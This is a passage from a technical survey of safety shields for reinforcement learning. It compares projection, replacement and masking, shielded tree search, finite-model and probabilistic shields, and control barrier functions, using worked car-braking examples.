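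When the projection is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward can't remove the zero from the chain rule. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic to predict future penalties and let the policy learn from it directly. An older remedy adds the size of the current correction to the policy's training objective, but this can push the policy only as far as the edge of the safe set. With one or the other, TD3 did at least as well as with the projection in the environment and a penalty in the reward, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

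A penalty also changes the policy's objective. In the navigation task, the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, and all the remedies slightly reduced A2C's performance. On the pendulum, a large penalty weight made some results much worse.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a policy gains from training with its shield. They used PPO to train policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, with a shield that makes the smallest sufficient correction. A policy trained without the shield but flown with it scored 200 out of a possible 250. A policy trained with the shield, a penalty for corrections and safe starting positions scored 214.

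Most of that gain didn't require a shield in training, since a simple penalty for breaking the limits raised the score to 210. The scores also varied by about 14 points either way. The clearer benefit was safety during training. The unshielded learners broke the limits in 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with 0.22% with the shield, which the researchers had loosened slightly so that its optimisation always had a solution. Each simulated training step took about five times as long with the shield. On a real drone, the policy trained with the shield scored 316 out of 375, the one trained with only a penalty scored 312, and the one trained with neither scored 264.

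Training with a shield can also make a policy dependent on it. When the researchers switched the shield off, the simulated policy's score fell from 214 to 31. A penalty ten times as large kept the score at 211 with or without the shield, but the drone still broke the limits when it flew without the shield.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare all three methods. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a quadrotor steady under random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, which reduced its state to six numbers and its action to two. Every method on a given task used the same control-invariant set, so differences in performance came from how the shield changed actions, not how it checked them. The researchers trained five algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous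 actions and one with discrete actions. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

No shielded learner left the safe set. Without a shield, the three algorithms with continuous actions still had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the quadrotor after training. Unshielded PPO with a finite list of actions had no violations after training, and its reward of −0.11 equalled that of the best shielded version of the same algorithm.

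Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward during quadrotor training. The table compares its results after training with those for projection, where both methods recorded the policy's own action and applied no penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Replacement: reward | Replacement: intervention rate | Projection: reward | Projection: intervention rate |
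|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, finite list | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| DQN | −0.05 | 0% | −0.09 | 12% |
| SAC | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |

Replacement won four of the five comparisons, and its average was −0.18 against −0.24. Masking was erratic, beating both other methods with TD3, at −0.16, but coming last with continuous PPO, at −0.43. The methods hardly differed on the pendulum, where most combinations ended with nearly the same reward.

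Differences in intervention rates may partly explain the result. Projection moves every unsafe command to the edge of the safe set, where the next command is likely to be unsafe too. A random safe action is usually further inside the set, and it lets the learner explore parts of the set it might not have tried. Krasowski and colleagues found that low intervention rates often went with high rewards, though that doesn't establish which causes which. Masking had a separate disadvantage, because a centred box can leave out many safe actions.

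The tasks probably favoured replacement. A quadrotor that has to hover does best near the middle of its safe set, so an action that moves it away from the edge also tends to help with the task. The benchmark has no task like driving a car close past a parked lorry, where the best safe action may lie right at the edge of the set of safe actions. Projection would put the action there, but a random replacement usually wouldn't.

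Krasowski and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to real systems, since engineers often reduce a complex machine to a simple model with an added disturbance. This argument is good for the safety check but weaker for learning, because a policy that drives from camera images has a much harder problem to solve even if its shield uses a simple model. They also call for more complex benchmarks before anyone draws firmer conclusions.

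### Later comparisons

Even so, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the benchmark when it describes replacement as often the easiest method to implement and the best performing.

Stolz and colleagues reached a different result using masks with more flexible shapes than boxes. They compared three masks against random replacement, using PPO on four tasks. With the "generator mask", the policy picks a point in a cube, and a linear formula turns the cube into a flat-sided safe set. The "distributional mask" cuts off the unsafe part of the policy's probability distribution and samples from what remains.

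On two quadrotor tasks, one in 2D and one in 3D, masks and replacement performed about equally well. On a task where an agent must get around an obstacle to reach a goal, replacement averaged −60 and the masks between −20 and +19. The gap was larger on a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on total motor power, where only about 8% of possible commands were within the limit. Replacement averaged 235, the generator mask 1,444 and the ray mask 1,942. The walker's limit doesn't concern collisions, but the result shows that replacement can perform poorly when a policy seldom picks an allowed action.

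These results support the suspicion that hovering tasks make replacement look better than it is, but Stolz and colleagues did not test projection. Their masks also need a convex safe set, meaning one without dents or gaps. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but can't go straight on, has two separate ranges of safe steering angles, so its safe set isn't convex. Training on the walker took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a shield, 2.5 times as long with replacement and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out of that test.

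No method has proved best in every case. Replacement with a failsafe action is a sensible default when engineers can find one safe action but not the whole set. Masking is a good option when the list of actions is short or the safe set has a simple shape. Projection suits a finished policy that the shield should change as little as possible, provided the shield has a fallback.

### Pruning a search tree

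When a policy plans by tree search, the shield can also act during the search. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures by repeatedly following a promising path, adding a new branch at its end, estimating the outcome from there and updating the averages along the path. Checking only the action that the finished search recommends would keep the machine safe, but the plan might rely on later actions that the shield will block.

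Suppose the planner is choosing between coasting and braking for the car at 27.2 m. After coasting, its search tries accelerating, worth 10 points, and braking, worth 2. If it tries both equally often, it values coasting at the average, 6 points, and prefers it to braking now, which is worth 4. The car coasts, the shield blocks the acceleration, and the car brakes for 2 points. If the planner had deleted the unsafe acceleration from the search tree, it would have valued coasting at 2 points and braked at once.

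*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) applies this idea to robots that don't know their exact state. Such a robot plans with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states it might be in. Each possible future is a chain of actions and observations that change the belief. The planner tests the beliefs that result from an action, both before and after the next observation, and deletes the action if they violate a probabilistic safety constraint. It then removes the deleted action's contribution from the averages and visit counts stored in the tree, so past visits to an unsafe branch no longer distort the values.

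The pruned tree contains only actions that meet the constraint, so the robot can stop the search at any time and use the best action found so far. Earlier planners that adjusted a penalty weight during the search guaranteed their constraint only after the search converged, which in theory takes infinitely long. In simulations, the pruned search chose much safer actions than the baseline, even after very few passes through the tree, and consistently did better on the robot's objective. Zhitnikov and Indelman also prove that a version of their algorithm converges.

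Their guarantee limits the probability of harm and holds only for the tree built so far. A planner could provide the stronger guarantee of no collisions by pruning with a check based on a control-invariant set. For safety alone, it would need to check only the first action, since the shield checks again at every later step. Pruning the deeper branches as well ensures that the machine can carry out the plan.

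### When a learned critic does the pruning

Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, also prune a search tree, but a group of neural networks decides which branches to cut. The networks train in advance on a detailed simulator and learn to predict the future cost of each action. During planning, the search cuts a branch if

cost so far + discounted predicted cost > ĉ

where ĉ is the limit on expected cost. In the main test, a grid world called Rocksample, this planner earned higher rewards than the previous best cost-limited search and broke the limit less often. In a second grid world it had no violations.

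These results aren't proven, because the predictions can be wrong in either direction. When the networks disagree too much about an action, the planner ignores their prediction and keeps the branch. A shield, by contrast, must reject whatever it can't verify. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a strict limit on disagreement, the planner ignored most of the predictions, and as a result its average cost exceeded the cost limit. Violations also occurred when the training simulator overstated the accuracy of the robot's sensor by up to 32.5%.

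Even perfect predictions would not rule out harm, since the limit applies only to the average cost. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner of this type. It estimates the best trade-offs between reward and cost, then chooses randomly between two actions, with probabilities set so that the expected cost equals the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per journey, one action has an expected cost of zero, and another that earns more reward has an expected cost of 0.04. The planner will choose the riskier action a quarter of the time. Kurečka and colleagues also found that two earlier algorithms incorrectly updated the amount of cost still allowed after chance events, and could exceed the average limit even when the part of the tree they had already explored contained a policy that would have met it.

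## Shields computed from finite models

If a machine has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can find the safe set exactly by going through all of them. The first shields for reinforcement learning were computed this way from a safety rule and a finite model of the environment.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If d is the distance to the lorry, the car's rule is G(d > 0).

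Rules can also cover order and duration. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, half of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

In words, if the valve is open and closes at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps.

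A shield for this rule must track how long ago the valve moved. Software therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that uses its states to remember this and enters an error state when the rule is broken. Pairing the automaton's states with the model's states turns the rule into a list of states to avoid.

This translation works for safety rules, whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can still help by keeping the drone out of states from which it can no longer arrive, such as one with a flat battery.

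### Deleting states

As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the computer treats the problem as a game against the environment, which can pick any outcome that the model allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches a forbidden state. To find the states from which it can win, the computer follows three steps:

1. List every state that does not break the rule.
2. Delete each state from which no action is sure to lead to a state still on the list.
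3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more can go.

Deletion must be repeated because removing one state can leave another without a safe action. The procedure eventually ends because the list of states is finite. The remaining states, called the winning region, are the model's largest control-invariant set. An efficient program works backwards from the forbidden states and takes time proportional to the size of the model.

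For the car, d is the distance in cells and v is the speed, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car changes its speed by at most 1, then moves forward at its new speed. It crashes if d falls to 0 or below.

| Distance | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | Safe | Safe | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 1 |
| d = 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Deleted in round 1 |
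| d = 3 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Deleted in round 2 |
| d ≥ 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Round 1 deletes the states in which even braking causes an immediate crash. At d = 1 and v = 2, for example, the car slows to 1, moves one cell and hits the lorry. Round 2 deletes the state d = 3 and v = 3, because braking there avoids contact but takes the car to d = 1 and v = 2, which round 1 deleted. Round 3 finds nothing to delete. The safe states are those with d ≥ 1 for v ≤ 1, d ≥ 2 for v = 2 and d ≥ 4 for v = 3.

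Suppose the car is at d = 5 with v = 2. Braking leads to d = 4 and v = 1, and holding speed leads to d = 3 and v = 2. Both states are safe. Accelerating leads to d = 2 and v = 3, a state the computer deleted, so the shield forbids only acceleration.

The environment has no choices in this example, but in the water tank it chooses an outflow of 0 to 1 litres per second and, when the valve is open, an inflow of 1 to 2. Alshiekh and colleagues' game has 602 states. The resulting shield enforces two limits that do not appear in the rule. It prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add six litres. When the water is low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose three litres before a closed valve can open again.

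Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves the learner at least one action, and that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation no matter what the learner did afterwards. If the real environment does something the model excludes, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Tests on small problems

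Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task. The computation times they report are all two seconds or less per shield. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One world also had a moving opponent, and the other had bombs on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two consecutive steps. Only the unshielded learners broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

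In the second task, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, so it could turn parallel to a wall while getting about 23 pixels closer to it, well within the warning distance.

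The third task was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's score. In the water tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but they found it much sooner with one.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for a delivery drone that shares its airspace with a second drone. The model treats the second drone as an opponent trying to collide with the first. The shielded learner never had a collision and learned much faster than the unshielded one. The unshielded learner eventually avoided collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes in training.

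These tests show that a shield need not harm learning and can speed it up. They give little evidence of how well the method would work in traffic, because the models were tiny and, in the grid worlds, exact.

### From continuous motion to cells

A real car moves continuously, so engineers have to divide its states into cells before they can play the game. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this. In its method, an action leads from one cell to another if it can take the machine from at least one point in the first to at least one point in the second. A cell starts on the list only if every point in it obeys the rule. The computer then deletes cells as before. A shield that is safe for the cells is also safe for the continuous machine, because every real motion corresponds to a move between cells in the game.

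Coarse cells can make this method useless. Suppose an engineer divides the car's distance into 5 m cells and its speed into 1 m/s cells. The cell nearest the lorry includes contact, so the computer deletes it first. In the next cell, a car could be exactly 5 m from the lorry at 0.9 m/s. Even with full braking, it rolls forward 5 cm in a tenth of a second, into the deleted cell. The computer therefore deletes this cell too, then the one behind it, and so on along the whole road. To prevent this, the engineer has to give standstill its own cell and make the next speed cell narrow enough for the car to stop within one step. Shortening the distance cells doesn't help.

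Brorholt and colleagues had the same problem with a simulated ball that a player must keep bouncing. Their working grid had 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds to process. Coarser grids gave a less permissive shield or one with no safe actions at all. When they described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough and processing took 5 seconds. Energy suits the problem because it stays constant while the ball is in the air.

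However, the tool does not provide a complete proof. Calculating every move between cells is impossible for many systems, so the tool simulates the motion from sample points in each cell and can miss a rare outcome. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the finished shields statistically. With a policy trained under the shield, the ball stayed in play in all 10,000 runs, which puts the chance of failure below 0.053% with 99% confidence.

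Finite models also grow as quickly as the grids for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A car with ten possible distances and four possible speeds has 40 states, but six such cars together have about 4 billion. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Engineers keep models small by dropping features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or a drone's destination. The method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is still limited to finite lists of actions and to states that are discrete or have few dimensions.

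### Allowing a little risk

Suppose the grid car's brakes sometimes have no effect for a step. The environment can then make them fail every time, so the computer deletes every state in which the car is moving. The shield would keep the car parked even if the brakes failed only once in a million attempts.

A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if the lowest crash probability achievable afterwards exceeds a threshold ε. The user supplies a rule and a threshold, and the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* then computes these risks in advance for every state and action.

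If the brakes fail in 1% of attempts, the risks at d = 5 and v = 2 are about 0.01% for braking, 1.01% for holding speed and 100% for accelerating. With ε at 2%, the shield allows the car to hold its speed. The car then reaches d = 3 and has to brake. If the brakes fail there, it reaches d = 1 at speed 2 and can't avoid a crash. About 1% of these approaches end in a crash, even though the model is exact and the shield works as designed.

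Some shields instead use a relative threshold, for example blocking any action more than ten times as risky as the safest one available. That would stop the car from holding its speed here. But if the safest action carried a 10% risk, the same shield would allow one with a 90% risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that these shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

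A shield provably cannot always enforce a nonzero limit on crash probability without interfering with acceptable policies. Suppose a fair coin toss sends a car to one of two junctions, and at each junction one turn is safe and the other causes a crash. The specification allows a crash probability of up to 50%. A policy that takes the bad turn at only one junction meets this limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. When the policy chooses the bad turn at the left junction, the shield has no information about what it would have done at the right one. Blocking the turn may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing bad turns at both junctions can raise the crash probability to 100%. When the limit is zero, this conflict disappears, and the classic shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

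Heck and colleagues examine several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the policy would have behaved as safely as possible at the other junction, so it allows every acceptable policy but can also allow unacceptable ones. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other junction, so it keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a classic shield allows.

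A third option is to decide in advance at which junction the car may take the risk. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of past episodes. They add a risky choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The shield may change only between episodes, because if it changed during one, it could allow the bad turn at whichever junction the car reached, and the car would always crash.

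### Budgets and uncertain probabilities

A shield can also limit total risk by including the remaining risk allowance in the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this to guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation throughout training, provided the engineers know the probabilities that affect safety.

Engineers often have only estimates of the model's probabilities. If the brakes work in all 100 trials, the obvious estimate of their failure rate is zero, and a shield based on it would treat holding speed as harmless. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range. The model is again a game, but the opponent now picks probabilities from these ranges instead of picking outcomes.

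The shield starts with a budget p, the largest acceptable probability of a violation. At each step, the policy chooses probabilities for its actions and assigns a new budget to each state that could follow. The shield imposes two conditions:

- The budget for a state must be at least the shield's upper bound on the risk from there, assuming the safest behaviour and the worst probabilities in the ranges.
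- The expected value of the new budget, again with the worst probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the brakes' failure probability runs from 0 to 3.6%. At the upper end, holding speed at d = 5 and v = 2 carries a 3.7% risk. If the risk budget is 2%, the policy may hold its speed with a probability of at most about 52%, provided it brakes otherwise. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the interval ends at 0.37%, and the shield becomes more permissive, letting the policy hold its speed every time.

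The budget limits the total risk but doesn't forbid particular crashes. Even with perfect brakes, a 2% budget would let the policy accelerate into the lorry 2% of the time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows stays within the limit if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. To be 95% confident that they all do in a model with 1,000 possible transitions, engineers need each range to have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong, so large models need a lot of data. Engineers also can't prove from samples alone that a transition is impossible, even if it has never occurred. They must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

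The researchers tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields kept to the limit, but rewards were lower when data was scarce. In one version of Pacman, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The measured safety rates came from only 15 test episodes per configuration, averaged over three training runs, so the proof supports the guarantee better than the measurements do. The samples came from a simulator, and the confidence level does not cover differences between the simulator and the real world.

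*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same worst-case reasoning when developers have only a fixed dataset.

### ProSh, a shield with a learned critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a shield that uses no model. Instead, a neural network learns to estimate the lowest future cost after each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the remaining budget on average, the shield sometimes takes the action that seems safest instead. Suppose the policy's choices need an average budget of 0.04, the safest action needs none and 0.01 remains. If we ignore discounting, the shield takes the safest action three times out of four.

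ProSh limits expected cost, which is the weakest of the promises described at the start. The limit also depends on the network. If the starting budget x₀ covers the lowest cost that the network predicts, the bound is

expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the network's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. Developers rarely know the largest error of a neural network, so they can't easily turn the formula into a number they can rely on.

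The results were better than the bound might suggest. In two of the six simulated tasks, which restricted speed, ProSh stayed under the cost limit throughout training. In two others, which required a robot to circle inside a boundary, it stayed under the limit after a few steps. It did less well in the two tasks that most resemble collision avoidance, where a robot had to reach a goal around hazards. Its average cost was below the limit in both, but the spread between runs crossed the limit in at least one. The only method that was always safe on these two tasks earned almost no reward.

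### Shields that always have an answer

A shield computed by deleting states always has a safe action to offer, because the computer removes every state without one. Shields that work directly with continuous sensor readings often use hand-written rules, which can conflict. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes how to check the rules before deployment. A set of rules is realizable if, for every possible reading and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all of them. In the grid example, the rule "no contact at the next step" fails this test, because every action at d = 1 and v = 2 causes contact.

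Kim and colleagues built a shield for a wheeled robot that navigates without a map, using 23 laser distance readings. One rule forbids turning right if any reading is below a limit calculated for that laser, and others restrict left turns and movement forwards or backwards. The simulated robot has no inertia, so the shield only needs to check the next step. A robot that only avoids collisions may move back and forth in one place, so another rule forbids it from repeating a recent action in the same place.

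That rule can leave the robot with no allowed action. The shield groups similar actions together and remembers the most recent ones. With a coarse grouping and a memory of 100 steps, the robot ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a much finer grouping, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the formal check showed that it still could.

The check uses an extension of temporal logic that can handle real numbers. In general, such a check may never finish, but Kim and colleagues make sure theirs does by limiting how far back in time the rules can refer and by assuming that the robot's next position is fully determined by its current position and action.

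Without a shield, four trained policies collided in 1% to 4% of runs. With the collision rules, they had no collisions and their success rates hardly changed. A fifth policy, without access to its laser readings, collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero and raised its success rate from 22% to 40%. With the rule against repetition and a shield that chose the safe action with the closest turning speed, success rose to 69%, but about 1% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened because the lasers sense obstacles only in certain directions, and the researchers say more lasers would prevent them.

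The check can also be too strict, since it rejects a set of rules if they conflict in any state, including states the shielded robot could never reach. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the shield will find a safe action quickly. If the optimiser can't find the closest safe action in time, the shield uses any action that satisfies the rules, but Kim and colleagues say the time needed to compute one remains an open problem.

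## Barrier functions for continuous motion

A control barrier function is a formula for a safety margin. It lets a shield work with continuous motion without dividing it into cells. In each state, the shield calculates how fast each possible command would shrink the margin and rejects those that would shrink it too fast.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

For the car, a suitable margin is the one from earlier sections:

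h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the gap to the lorry, v the speed and b the braking limit of 8 m/s². The car can still stop in time as long as h is positive.

The simplest rule would forbid h from ever falling. But h stays constant only under full braking, so the car would have to brake fully however far away the lorry was. A theorem from the 1940s by Nagumo shows that a weaker rule is enough, namely that h must not fall when it is exactly zero. A shield that applied only this rule would do nothing until the last instant and then slam on the brakes. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a rule between these extremes. The margin may shrink, but the smaller it is, the more slowly it must do so:

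rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any increasing function of h with α(0) = 0. Engineers often choose α(h) = γh, where the constant γ is called the gain. A margin that starts at h₀ is then at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

To find the rate of change, engineers need a model of the machine, which they usually write as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The symbol ẋ means the rate at which the state x changes. The term f(x) is the change that happens with no command, such as the gap closing because the car is already moving, and g(x)u is the change that the command u adds. With ∇h(x) for the slope of h in each direction of the state, the rule becomes

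∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state that engineers claim is safe, at least one command within the machine's limits satisfies this inequality. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) state the main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions*: any controller that obeys the inequality keeps the machine in the set where h ≥ 0. The theorem also requires that the slope of h is not zero at the edge of the set and that the controller's output does not jump as the state changes.

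### The car's barrier

The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the command u is the car's acceleration, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

acceleration ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

At 30 m and 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop, so h is 5 m. With γ = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 8 × (5/20 − 1) = −6 m/s², so the car must brake at 6 m/s² or harder. With γ = 4 per second, the limit is zero, and the car may hold its speed. The step-by-step check from earlier would allow full acceleration, because the car would need only 27.77 m of the available 30 m. A low gain γ therefore makes the shield less permissive, and the car slows down long before it has to.

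This h is a control barrier function for every positive gain, because full braking keeps h constant, which satisfies the inequality whenever h is not negative. Ames and colleagues count it as a practical advantage that the inequality also drives a machine back into the safe set if noise pushes it out. The car can't recover this way, because h would have to increase and full braking only keeps it constant. At 22 m and 20 m/s, for example, h is −3 m, and the inequality requires more braking than the car has.

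The theorem also assumes the controller acts continuously. Suppose a shield with γ = 15 updates its command ten times a second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a margin of 1.4 m. The rule permits coasting, but the car covers 2 m before the next update, which exceeds the margin, so it can no longer stop in time. With γ = 4, the shield would permit coasting at this speed only with a margin of at least 5 m.

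### The closest allowed command

The shield usually combines the inequality with projection:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in the action space that satisfy the inequality

The double bars measure the distance between the two commands. Because the objective is quadratic and the safety constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic programme, which computers can solve quickly. With a single command, as in the car, the solution is the smaller of u_des and the limit. If the policy's command is +2 m/s² at 30 m, the shield outputs −6 m/s² with γ = 1 and zero with γ = 4. If the policy's command is −7 m/s², neither shield changes it.

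A machine with several actuators needs a solver that finishes before the next decision. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact method for one safety constraint and n actuators with limits. The method examines at most 2n breakpoints. It can be combined with a check for rounding errors that distinguishes between commands certified as feasible, problems certified to have no solution, and cases left undecided because of rounding.

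### Why the distance alone is not enough

If the margin is the gap itself, h = d, the command drops out of the inequality, because the gap changes at the rate −v whatever the car does with its pedals at that moment. The inequality reduces to v ≤ γd, which depends only on the current state. With γ = 1, a car with a gap of 22 m and a speed of 20 m/s satisfies it, so the shield would allow full acceleration even though a crash is already inevitable. Once the gap in metres is less than the speed in metres per second, no command satisfies the inequality, and the quadratic programme has no solution.

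Engineers often fix this by applying the rule twice. They define a second margin, w = pd − v, where p is again a gain, and limit how fast w may shrink. The command now appears:

acceleration ≤ p²d − 2pv

Ames and colleagues describe the exponential control barrier function, for margins that must be differentiated two or more times before the command appears in the expression. Most limits on a robot's position give margins of this kind.

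The new rule still doesn't account for the car's braking limit. At 30 m and 20 m/s with p = 1, it requires braking at 10 m/s². The car can brake at only 8 m/s², although that would stop it 5 m short of the lorry. If the car never exceeds 20 m/s, a gain p of 0.4 or less keeps the required braking within the limit. But with p = 0.4, the car must stay at least 50 m from the lorry at top speed, twice the distance it needs to stop.

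Ames and his co-authors had a similar problem in their 2016 simulations of adaptive cruise control. Their first barrier kept the car at least as far from the one ahead as it would travel in 1.8 seconds. The simulated car kept this distance but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking, because the programme did not limit the force at the wheels. They then derived two barriers that account for a force limit. One is simple and cautious, and the other is as permissive as possible if rolling resistance is ignored. They also derived a barrier for lane keeping, with a formula like the car's: the distance to the edge of the lane minus the sideways speed squared over twice the permitted acceleration.

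### Candidates and valid barriers

Kim calls a function like h = d a candidate barrier function. A candidate is any smooth function whose positive values mark collision-free states. It becomes valid only when someone shows that, in each of these states, at least one command within the machine's real limits satisfies the inequality.

By definition, a control barrier function requires a suitable command to exist in every state, so papers that skip this step can end up with a circular guarantee, as in Kim's speed-of-light example. Writing the inequality into a quadratic programme doesn't fix this, because the guarantee lapses as soon as the programme has no solution.

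An experiment may not expose the mistake if the robot has no inertia, like the arm models mentioned earlier. Kim calls such robots passively safe because they stay safe when their command is zero. He doesn't count how many papers rely on them, so the tutorial shows that the mistake is easy to make but not how common it is.

Kim's simulations support the point about experiments. A mobile robot had to cross a 10 m square with ten round obstacles, in 100 random trials per setting. When the robot had no inertia, it never collided, whether it used a barrier function or a naive check that the next position was free. A three-joint arm controlled by velocity never collided either. When Kim gave the mobile robot inertia and limited its acceleration to 5 m/s², it collided in 87% to 93% of trials with the naive check.

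For the same robot with a barrier rule applied twice, the collision rate depended on the gain and the top speed:

| Gain | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

A developer who watched only for solver failures would have missed most of the collisions. In the setting with an 82% collision rate, the programme lacked a solution in only 2% of trials, and the highest such rate in any setting was 8%.

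The absence of collisions at low gains does not prove that those gains are valid, because a hundred collision-free trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Kim acknowledges that trials can refute a barrier function by producing a collision but can't confirm one.

Even a robot without inertia is hard to protect from moving obstacles, because standing still may not be safe. In a second simulation, Kim sent such a robot through a crowd of 20 moving obstacles. A learned policy collided in 19.4% of episodes, and adding a reward for respecting the barrier inequality during training lowered this to 15.6%. Adding a quadratic programme at run time reduced the rate to 10.8% for the first policy and 9.8% for the second. Kim says the remaining collisions occur because constraints for several obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and because the controller acts only at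 intervals.

### Ways to build a valid barrier

Kim's remedies all change the claim until someone can verify it. Engineers can lower the gain, so the machine starts slowing earlier and needs less force. They can also limit the speed, claim safety for fewer states, or replace the candidate with a function that accounts for the machine's limits from the start.

One way to find a barrier function that is valid under input limits is to simulate an evasive manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest clearance if the machine began the manoeuvre in state x and continued it forever. For a car that brakes fully, h(x) equals d − v²/(2b). Under mild conditions, h is a valid barrier function because the manoeuvre itself is always an allowed command. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) addresses the same problem using backup manoeuvres, which the next section covers.

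A computer can also search for h among polynomials using sum-of-squares programming. A sum of squares can't be negative, so each required inequality holds in every state if the computer can write it as "this sum of squares ≥ 0". Ames and colleagues mention barriers for cruise control and lane keeping found this way. For machines with few state variables, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is another option.

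*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) proposes candidate barrier functions first and verifies them in a separate step. The candidates are for a car steering around a fixed round obstacle, and the distance they require depends on the car's heading. In one example, the car must stay 4 m from the obstacle when pointing directly away from it and about 7.7 m when pointing straight at it. A program then checks that, for each heading, some steering angle within the car's limits satisfies the barrier inequality. The shield is built only after this check, as a neural network that passes safe steering commands and replaces unsafe ones.

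In the CARLA driving simulator, this shield reduced collisions with a pedestrian by 99.4% to 100%. The proof covers a simplified car that can change its steering angle instantly, so it doesn't strictly apply to the simulator's more detailed vehicles.

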